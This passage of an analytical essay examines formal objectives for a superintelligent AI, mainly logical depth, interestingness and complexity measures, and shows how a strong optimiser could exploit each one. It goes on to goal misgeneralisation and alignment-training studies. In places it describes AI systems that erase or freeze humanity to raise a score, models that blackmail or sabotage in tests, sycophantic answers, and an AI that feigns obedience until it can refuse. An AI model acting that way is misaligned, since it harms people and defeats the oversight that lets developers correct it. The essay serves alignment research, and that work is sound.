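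### Benthall's three formulas

Benthall posted *Proposal* on LessWrong after hearing the philosopher Nick Bostrom speak about superintelligence. He asked what one should tell an all-powerful machine to maximise. He wanted to avoid the end of human history. If a machine killed everyone and wiped out all memory of us, he wrote, it would be as if we had never existed.

Benthall started with D(x), the logical depth of x in computing steps, and D(x/w), its depth when the computer is given w. Let u describe the universe at some future time, and let h describe humanity when the machine starts work. Benthall imagined that h would cover DNA, brains, culture and technology, and perhaps all of recorded history.

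Evolution and culture have already done a vast amount of computing, and he wanted the machine to continue it instead of starting afresh. A future that grows out of human history should be much quicker to compute for someone who already has h. His first formula was

f(u) = D(u/h) ÷ D(u)

but this gets the idea backwards, since the ratio is low when h helps. While answering comments he tried (D(h) + D(u/h)) ÷ D(u). In a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, he settled on

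g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

which is the number of steps that having h saves. The table compares the three formulas, using invented figures in which D(h) is 100.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 1 | 100 |
| The machine erases people and computes something unrelated | 150 | 150 | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| The machine leaves the universe blank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 0 |

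The first two formulas rank human survival last, and the second gives a blank universe the highest score by a wide margin. Only g ranks the futures in the order Benthall wanted.

He explained g with two timelines. In Q, human life continues for another couple of thousand years. In R, crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, which spreads through the galaxy. Suppose both have reached the same depth, c. In R, this machinery has overwritten everything people did, so starting from h does not shorten the computation of r, D(r/h) is about c, and g is about zero. In Q, a computer can start from h and continue to q, so D(q/h) is well below c and g is higher.

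Benthall claimed only that g would keep humanity in existence. One commenter objected that the first formula did not distinguish a future in which someone stubs a toe from one in which they don't. Benthall replied that humanity goes on existing while people stub their toes all the time. He treated a good life for everyone as a separate problem, so his proposal does not address the flourishing premise.

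### Problem solvers, cogs and codes

A commenter called Manfred asked why the machine would let a brain go on thinking when it could overwrite the brain with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to a hard kind of logic puzzle. Benthall replied that the solver would raise D(u), the denominator of his first formula, and so lower the score. But the answers to the puzzles would raise the numerator too. If the answers brought D(u) to 10,000 and h saved at most 100 steps, the ratio would be at least 0.99. The objection therefore succeeds against the first formula but largely fails against g. Unrelated answers add the same amount to both of g's terms, so the machine would gain nothing from them, and it would lose whatever part of h it had erased.

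In another scenario from the same discussion, people carry out the steps of a huge computation by hand. Benthall thought that this world would score poorly because its results would not depend on anything particular to humanity. He contrasted it with a "Montessori World" in which everyone makes art about the human condition. The commenter saw no reason to expect a predictable difference in depth between the two, which is correct for g. Both worlds contain living people with human bodies and languages, so h saves about the same number of steps in each. Whatever the people then produce, whether puzzle answers or paintings, adds the same amount to D(u) and D(u/h).

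The same arithmetic undermines one of Benthall's later replies. A commenter on the second post feared that the machine would keep people drugged in pods and feed them selected information. Benthall answered that human choices are among the most complex things people compute, so the machine would favour freedom. But choices made after the machine starts aren't in h and don't add to g.

The objection from codes used a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message it hides. Without the pad, the encrypted message looks like noise, which is shallow. But the shortest program that produces it from the pad first computes the original message and then encrypts it, which takes a long time if that message is deep. So a string can be deeper relative to the pad than on its own. If h served as the pad, the AI could fill the universe with apparent noise and raise the first formula's value far above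 1, the upper limit Benthall had assumed.

He replied that a pad is random and shallow, whereas h is deep. That isn't enough, because a deep description can also contain plenty of random detail, as a full scan of humanity certainly would. Changing the formula works better, since the same trick makes g negative.

Another commenter thought that physics and human brains both compute so inefficiently that the fastest way to compute any future would bypass them. Benthall suggested measuring depth on a machine that simulates physics, reasoning that nothing built inside our physics could compute an outcome before physics produced it. But a laptop can already calculate where the Moon will be in a hundred years in well under a second.

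### Repeated hashing of h

A hash function scrambles an input of any length into a short string. Security engineers sometimes hash a password repeatedly, thousands of times, to slow down password guessing, which is called key stretching. A commenter on the second post concluded that an AI maximising g would repeatedly hash h in the same way and tile the universe with the result. Another agreed that a universe can be easier to compute with h than without it even if the computation uses none of h's interesting features.

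Benthall objected that tiling would limit the universe's depth, and asked whether the hash would be random in the algorithmic sense. A program that contains the 256 bits and prints them is far shorter than one that first works out h, so the hash is shallow however many rounds it took to compute. A universe tiled with it therefore has a g of zero or less.

The AI could get round this by hashing h together with 1, then with 2, and so on, until the output was longer than the shortest description of h. A program for the output would then presumably have to produce h first, so having h would save about D(h) steps. The commenters were right that g can be high for a scrambled function of humanity in which nobody could recognise a person.

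### A stored copy comes close to the maximum

In the first thread, Benthall gave a rough inequality for a deep string w:

D(x/w) > D(x) − D(w)

He didn't use it to work out how high g can go. If x is u and w is h, rearranging it gives

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h) < D(h)

Having h can't save more steps than it takes to produce h, because a computer without h could produce it first and then continue.

Let u be a universe that contains a stored copy of h and nothing else of any depth. D(u) is about D(h), and D(u/h) is only the time needed to copy h. In the units of the table, g is about 100 − 1 = 99 when the limit is 100. Two thousand more years of human history could raise this by at most 1. Living people might score a little lower than the copy if they lost languages or crafts that took a lot of computing to produce.

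Benthall's own estimates lead to the same result. When a commenter proposed that the machine put people in stasis pods and superheat the Moon, Benthall replied that heat adds entropy but not depth, so D(u) would stay at about D(h) and D(u/h) would be low. He thought the machine could do better by freezing humanity and growing "fractal grey goo", which would make D(u/h) roughly D(u) − D(h). Substituting either estimate into g gives about D(h), so frozen people reach the limit with or without the goo.

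Someone had also asked in the first thread why the machine wouldn't store scans of everyone's brains in a secure facility and kill the originals. Benthall compared such a safeguard to freezing the ill until doctors can cure them, and thought it would still count as maintaining human existence. But doctors would freeze the ill in order to revive them later, whereas an AI that maximised g would gain almost nothing by reviving anyone.

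The inequality doesn't hold for every pair of strings. To see when it does, take a program p that produces h in D(h) steps and a program q that turns h into u in D(u/h) steps. Run one after the other, they produce u in D(h) + D(u/h) steps. D(u) can't be greater than this if three conditions hold:

- No much shorter program can replace p and q together. One could if p and q repeated a lot of the same information.
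- The significance parameter, the number of spare bits that a program may have, is large enough for D(u) to cover the spare bits of both programs.
- The computer can run the two programs in sequence with little extra work.

Some versions of depth count only programs almost as short as the shortest one for u. These need the further condition that u still contain nearly all the information in h. Otherwise the joined program includes details about humanity that u doesn't need, which make it too long to count. A future could then exceed the limit, but only by losing much of the information in h. The stored copy meets the further condition, and its own score requires only that h take far longer to compute than to copy.

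Benthall also proposed a variant, g*, that replaces the fastest running time with a weighted average over many programs. He hoped it would give some credit to every process under way in humanity, including the gradual working out of what people value. A stored copy scores well on g* for the same reason as before.

### Asking what people would find interesting

A measure can also define interestingness by what people judge to be interesting. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model what people would find interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned their taste.

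OMNI is meant to help an AI agent choose which task to practise next. An agent that follows learning progress, the rate at which its success at a task is changing, can waste time on trivial variations, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI still uses learning progress, but multiplies a task's chance of selection by 0.001 if a language model classifies the task as boring.

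One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 useful tasks with 1,023 that the agent could never complete and 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood. They also used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which the language model invented the tasks itself. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

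| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI learned 14 of the 15 useful tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. It did almost as well as an agent that used perfect judgements of which tasks were interesting. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew their tasks at random, and most were too difficult, so OMNI may have done better partly because it suggested easier tasks.

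A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), had the language model write the code for whole environments, such as a bridge with moving segments for a robot to cross. The model then compared each new task with similar earlier ones and discarded any it judged uninteresting. Without these judgements of interest, the system produced a less varied set of tasks. It also made less progress, but that comparison is partly circular because the measure of progress relied on a language model's judgement of which tasks were interesting.

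*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) reports that by late 2026 language models were the usual judges of interest. Not everyone who worked on OMNI-EPIC still uses them this way, though. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) still uses a language model to write game levels, but chooses which levels to build on by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The agent scored 17% better than the best rival method. It had a fixed game to master, which may explain why the method could do without a judge of interest.

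### How well models know human taste

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to rate how interesting they found problems based on school mathematics contests. Language models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. The average ratings of one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as could be expected. But when language models wrote the problems, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which means they accounted for about 11% of the variation. An AI that invents its own tasks would have to rely on judgements of problems like these. The reasoning models also rated harder problems as more interesting far more consistently than people did.

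Gangloff tested whether a model could tell interesting theorems from duller ones. For each of 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. The tested model picked out the original 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. It did better on results from standard lists of important theorems. It was a fairly small model from 2024, and current ones may do better. High agreement between people and a model can also mean very little. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and GPT-4o agreed closely about which images were interesting, but both rated almost all of them as interesting.

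Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that what teaches a person may teach an AI nothing. They also argue that a language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn, and that an AI may need to make progress in fields where human intuition is no guide. In an earlier version, they called human taste an "external social heuristic" and urged researchers to move beyond human filtering. If they are right, a developer who wants the most capable self-improving AI has a reason to take human judgement out of the measure.

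Even if developers left it in, it would do little to protect people. OMNI needs a model of human opinion, which would still work if everyone died. What people find interesting is also a poor guide to how they want to live, since they like reading about wars, shipwrecks and murders. An AI that arranged the world to interest readers might well keep people in it but would have little reason to protect them from harm.

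### What the formula adds to h

A commenter on Benthall's second post asked why programmers who had specified h would need g, since they could tell the AI not to let h cease to exist. The commenter granted that g avoids the need to define "cease to exist", but thought this a small gain compared with the difficulty of specifying h.

Benthall conceded that if someone could simply program in "keep humanity alive", his derivation might be unnecessary. He doubted that anyone could formally define what is essential about humanity. Describing everything that might be relevant seemed easier to him, because the description could include whatever is valuable and leave it to be identified later.

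He is probably right that a broad description is easier to produce than a definition. But a direct instruction could use the same broad description, as the commenter had pointed out. Another commenter doubted that programmers could be sure of including everything important without also including everything unimportant. Benthall hoped that AI would develop slowly enough for people to correct omissions. The commenter asked how they would find the errors with no better version for comparison. A complete description of humanity also includes cancer and prisons, and neither g nor the direct instruction tells the AI to treat them differently from music.

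The formula's only addition to h is a weight for each part, based on how much computing the part took to produce. This may be worse than no weighting. Life is about 4 billion years old, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only 6 or 7 million years ago. If depth had built up evenly since life began, an AI that let every human die but kept the chimpanzees would still get more than 99% of the maximum score. Human culture may have involved far more computing than this assumes, but nobody knows how much.

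## Whether a measure survives strong optimisation

How far g favours people over chimpanzees depends on how one counts computing steps, and anyone who writes one of the other measures into an AI must make similar choices. They must choose a computer to run the programs, a way to encode the world, the details to blur, a limit on computing time and a period over which to add up the score. In an easy comparison, such as Earth with Mars, almost any choice gives the same answer. But an AI that searches for the highest score will reach cases where the answer depends on the choice.

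### The reference computer

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer can change Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal computers U and V of the usual kind, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a fixed program that makes U imitate V. Placing it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that prints x on U, and the same works in the other direction. If U runs the programming language Lisp and V runs Python, c is roughly the length of a program that interprets one language in the other. Bédard notes that the constant may be large, but it stops mattering once the strings are long enough. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

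The theorem also covers unreasonable computers. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine designed to print rows of 0s so rarely that they count as the most complex strings of their length. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given string, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity. Suppose x is a scan of a city that takes 10²⁰ bits after compression, and y is a random string of 10¹⁹ bits. On an ordinary computer, x is more complex. But if the scan is built into the chip and a one-letter command prints it, K(x) is 8 bits and y is far more complex. The theorem still holds, because c is now about 10²⁰ bits.

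Changing the computer can alter the gap between two scores by at most 2c, so it cannot reverse a lead of more than 2c. If c is a few hundred bits, no reasonable computer can reverse the steam's lead of about 5 × 10²⁸ bits over a person. Sophistication is much more sensitive to the choice of computer because, with unlimited computing time, a city and a cloud of steam have almost equal scores, and a change of a few hundred bits could put either first.

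Logical depth can also change enormously when its significance parameter s changes by a single bit. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, proved that there is an infinite sequence of strings whose depth, at a suitable s for each, grows faster than any computable function. At s + 1, the depth of the same strings is computable. Anyone who defines an AI's goal by depth must therefore choose s to the exact bit. They must also choose a computer that wastes little time, and *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) reports that Charles Bennett restricted his definition to "fast" universal machines for this reason.

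### Codes, meanings and blurring

Video files often store a frame as its differences from an earlier one. Suppose the earlier frame shows static made of a million black and white dots. A screen that still shows that static has a code of all 0s, while a blank screen has a code that looks like a million coin tosses. If the code instead records each dot directly, the static scores about a million bits and the blank screen almost none.

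*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) considers the extreme case of complexity's dependence on a code. It measures the complexity of a behaviour by the number of words in its shortest description, where each word stands for a fact about the world. If the vocabulary has a word for every possible fact, each behaviour has a one-word description and all are equally complex. Behaviours differ in complexity only when the vocabulary leaves facts out. Real machines have limited vocabularies, so complexity remains useful in practice, but physics alone does not determine which vocabulary an AI should use.

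A code may also treat different strings as equivalent. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, defines complexity relative to an interpreter that sorts messages by meaning. If a message has s letters from an alphabet of N, and ω of the possible messages mean the same as x, then for large s

C(x) = s log₂ N − log₂ ω

There are about a million strings of 20 binary digits. If a reader finds all but a thousand of them meaningless and counts all gibberish as one meaning, a random string scores about 0.001 bits, and a string with a meaning of its own scores 20. A universal computer that tells every string apart would give the random string the top score. The reader's judgement excludes noise, but an AI would need a formal model of the reader to apply it.

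Standish tried the formula on Tierra, a simulated world in which short computer programs compete and evolve. He treated two programs as equivalent if they interacted with the others in the same way. In one run, the programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not rise. An 80-instruction program present at the start had a complexity of about 70 instructions, the highest of the 26 types, while a later program of 397 instructions had a complexity of 34, so ranking the two by length would have reversed their order. Standish acknowledged that the results depend heavily on what counts as the same behaviour.

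Blurring also makes different states equivalent, and it can add false structure, as it did along the ragged boundary in the simulated coffee cup. Even when it adds none, the width of the blur matters. Suppose a painter covers two walls, each a metre square, with black and white squares, tossing a coin to choose the colour of each square. The squares are a millimetre wide on the first wall and five centimetres wide on the second. At full resolution, the first wall takes a million bits to describe and the second about 400. After averaging over patches a centimetre wide, the first is an almost even grey and takes hardly any bits, while the second still takes about 400.

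### Computing time and the scoring period

Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a million-digit string x after a trillion steps, and no program much shorter than x can print it sooner. Let y record a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time. Describing y takes about 500,000 bits.

| Time limit | Score of x | Score of y |
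|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ steps | about 1,000,000 bits | about 500,000 bits |
| 10¹³ steps | 1,000 bits | about 500,000 bits |

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) measures depth as Kᵗ(x) − K(x). By this measure, x scores about 999,000 bits with the shorter time limit and zero with the longer one.

The scoring period can change an AI's decision even if everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose keeping people scores 10 points a year, while replacing them scores nothing for the 100 years the replacement takes and 15 points a year afterwards. Over 200 years, keeping people scores 2,000 points and replacing them scores 1,500. Over 1,000 years, the totals are 10,000 and 13,500. The totals are equal at 300 years. If future scores are discounted by more than about 0.4% a year, keeping people scores higher over any period. If the scores are added up forever without discounting, both totals are infinite,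 and the formula needs another rule to compare them.

### Scores that no program can calculate

Another difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A longer program, with perhaps 1,000 more bits of instructions, could use it to check strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeded a million bits. An 11,000-bit program would then have printed a string that only programs longer than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

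Testing every short program doesn't work either, because some programs run for ever and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) bases its proof on this result. An AI could run all programs side by side and keep the shortest that had printed x so far. Whenever a shorter one finished, the AI's estimate of K(x) would fall and its estimate of logical depth would rise, because the shorter program would have taken longer to run. Both estimates would eventually be right, but the AI couldn't in general tell when.

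Researchers therefore use compressors. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains that the length of a compressor's output is an upper limit on K. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) states that the approximation improves in proportion to the string's length. It does not improve in this way for a patterned file that someone has encrypted. A program of about 10,400 bits can print the billion digits from Yudkowsky's encryption box, but gzip finds no pattern in them and uses about a billion bits, nearly 100,000 times the length of the program.

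An AI that maximised the compressed size of its surroundings could exploit simpler faults in the compressor. gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so a random megabyte copied a thousand times compresses no better than a gigabyte of fresh noise. A measure that used a compressor to find structure would err in the opposite direction, scoring people's encrypted messages no higher than static. A better compressor would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by secure encryption.

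### Goals defined by physics

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark asked which goals would keep their meaning as an AI learned more about the world. He imagined an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It might encourage church attendance at first, then study the brain and conclude that souls don't exist, which would leave its goal undefined. Tegmark warned that a goal such as making human life meaningful could fail in the same way. He traced words such as "interesting" and "beautiful" to preferences that humans evolved, so a superintelligence might be unable to define them rigorously.

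He argued that goals stated in physical quantities would stay well defined. One candidate is entropy, but a universe at maximum entropy is uniform and unchanging. He named five others, each of which an AI could raise without making anyone's life better:

| Candidate | A way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Share of all matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* | Produce more bodies, whatever their lives are like |
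| Causal entropy, a stand-in for the number of futures still open | Gain more power over what happens next |
| The AI's ability to predict the future | Remove whatever is hard to predict |
| The universe's computing capacity | Turn matter into computers |
| The amount of consciousness, which Tononi equates with integrated information | Build grids of logic gates |

Tegmark himself objected to the last candidate, asking whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones. He also doubted that physics allows a complete goal, which would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. Time may have no end, and an arrangement reached earlier would usually not last.

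He concluded that people are "a historical accident" and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a rigorous goal could better achieve it by eliminating them. His first candidate is a partial exception, since a universe full of human bodies contains humans. But using it would require defining a human as an arrangement of particles, which raises the same dilemma Benthall faced with h. Another, trivial exception is a function that equals 1 if the world is in state h, with humanity flourishing, and 0 otherwise. It is well defined and its optimum includes people, but writing it down takes about as many bits as describing h.

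Tegmark's conclusion is therefore plausible only for formulas much shorter than a description of humanity, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. Physical quantities are also less permanent than he suggests. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and a machine told to maximise caloric would have ended up in the same position as the machine counting souls.

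### The complexity-of-value thesis

The complexity-of-value thesis is explicit about the length of the formula. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from a website on AI alignment, an AI that must act well without consulting people any further needs a large amount of information in its goal. The article breaks the thesis into three claims:

1. Human values consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure, and they don't seem to reduce to one another.
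2. No simple principle generates all these facts. Arbital cites Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce human values to compression as a cautionary example.
3. The whole is fragile. An AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte goal might achieve none of its value, and not 95%, if the missing part said that someone had to be conscious to enjoy the result.

Arbital illustrates the first claim with an AI told to create worthwhile happiness. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Each correction supplies a fact the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier corrections.

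The article also explains why values that go together in ordinary life stop doing so under optimisation. A little more freedom often makes a person happier, so an AI with little power might promote freedom to increase happiness. A powerful AI that optimised only for happiness could do better by making large numbers of brains and setting them to maximum happiness. The link between varied movement and good moods could break in the same way.

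For the second claim, Arbital relies partly on counting. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one in 10²³ strings of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. This would settle the matter for a random string, but human values are a product of evolution, so a short program could in principle find them by simulating the history of life. Arbital accepts this and restricts the thesis to methods that developers could actually use. Its example of an unacceptable method is to create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species in search of one like ours.

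Another reply is that human values are more common than they look. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, an online post, argues that an AI that killed everyone would not go on to create something people would admire. Goals close to human values are a tiny fraction of those that training could produce, it argues, and simpler goals would perform just as well in training. One commenter suggested that much of human value may arise from curiosity and the pursuit of power, which other minds could share. Another compared training to aiming a probe at Mars, where a small error gives a near miss. The reply was that a deceptive AI would appear to be on course until its developers released it. The commenters' suggestions have some force as predictions about what an AI might value, but they address a scenario in which the AI has already killed everyone.

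A commenter on the Arbital article thought the thesis made little practical difference, because even people who wanted nothing but diamonds would not be confident enough of the exact specification to commit to it irrevocably. The commenter allowed one possible exception, the view that complexity itself should be maximised. But the difficulties with computers, codes and time limits apply to that view too.

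### Goals learned from people

The best reply is that a goal can tell the AI to find out what people want, for instance by asking them when an instruction is ambiguous, instead of describing the good future itself. Arbital excludes such "meta" goals from the thesis, so a short one could be acceptable. Arbital also says that nobody yet knows a simple rule for turning observations of people into their true values.

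Language models make this approach more practical because they have already learned human concepts from text. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined telling an AI to be moral in the sense that human literature gives to the word, as people would understand it if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He thought developers should not start with that instruction because they would get it wrong. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in ordinary language how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and it also relies on human concepts the models have already learned. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

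So far the approach has worked better than the thesis might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A learned concept is most reliable near the examples it was learned from. For example, language models predicted people's interest in contest problems well, but did much worse on problems that language models had written. An AI searching for extreme scores would look far from any example.

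### Goals that look alike in training

Even a perfect formula would be useless if developers couldn't make an AI pursue it. Alexander argued that training is too imprecise to do this, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards. He described an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Its real goal might be to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by destroying the solar system, since there would then be no atoms there for it to be ignorant about.

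Suppose a goal gives a yes-or-no answer in each of 40 situations, and training covers 30 of them. A system that answers all 30 correctly could still answer the other ten in any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. No training run can offer a real choice between keeping the Earth and replacing it, so that choice will always be among the ten that training doesn't cover.

Using the formula itself as the reward doesn't remove the problem. Tegmark pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but they evolved preferences that served this purpose in their environment. People now use contraceptives to have sex without having children, and drink diet sodas to satisfy their desire for sugar without the calories. An AI rewarded for compression progress might likewise come to value whatever had usually accompanied that progress.

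Many goals can fit an AI's training, and what it does outside that training depends on which of them it tends to learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different synthetic documents about how the models were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models came to hold different values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas.

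| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas very like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Training on the advice data did, although that data looked much less like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and misbehaviour returned to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65%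 to 19%.

These results suggest that rewarding an AI for curious-looking actions would be a poor way to make it curious, and explaining the reasons for curiosity might work better. But the explanation would be in ordinary language, so the AI would learn something like the human idea of curiosity rather than a formula such as compression progress. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that the methods may work less well as models become more capable.

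OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in similar settings, but that this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones led to little difference in behaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and documents, so both findings may be correct.

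Subtle failures also occur in released models. Qureshi, who interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. However, Evans thinks that narrow training in good behaviour may spread to good behaviour in general.

Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, and he said this work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Developers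 who wanted to know which version of curiosity an AI had learned would therefore find out less from its written reasoning and would have to rely more on inspecting its internal activity.

Alexander proposed building an AI that follows orders before trying to build one with a permanent goal. Musk could order such an AI to be as curious as possible, and order it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop. An AI could also seem obedient without being so, for example by obeying only until it is strong enough to refuse, so developers would have to detect this while they could still correct it.
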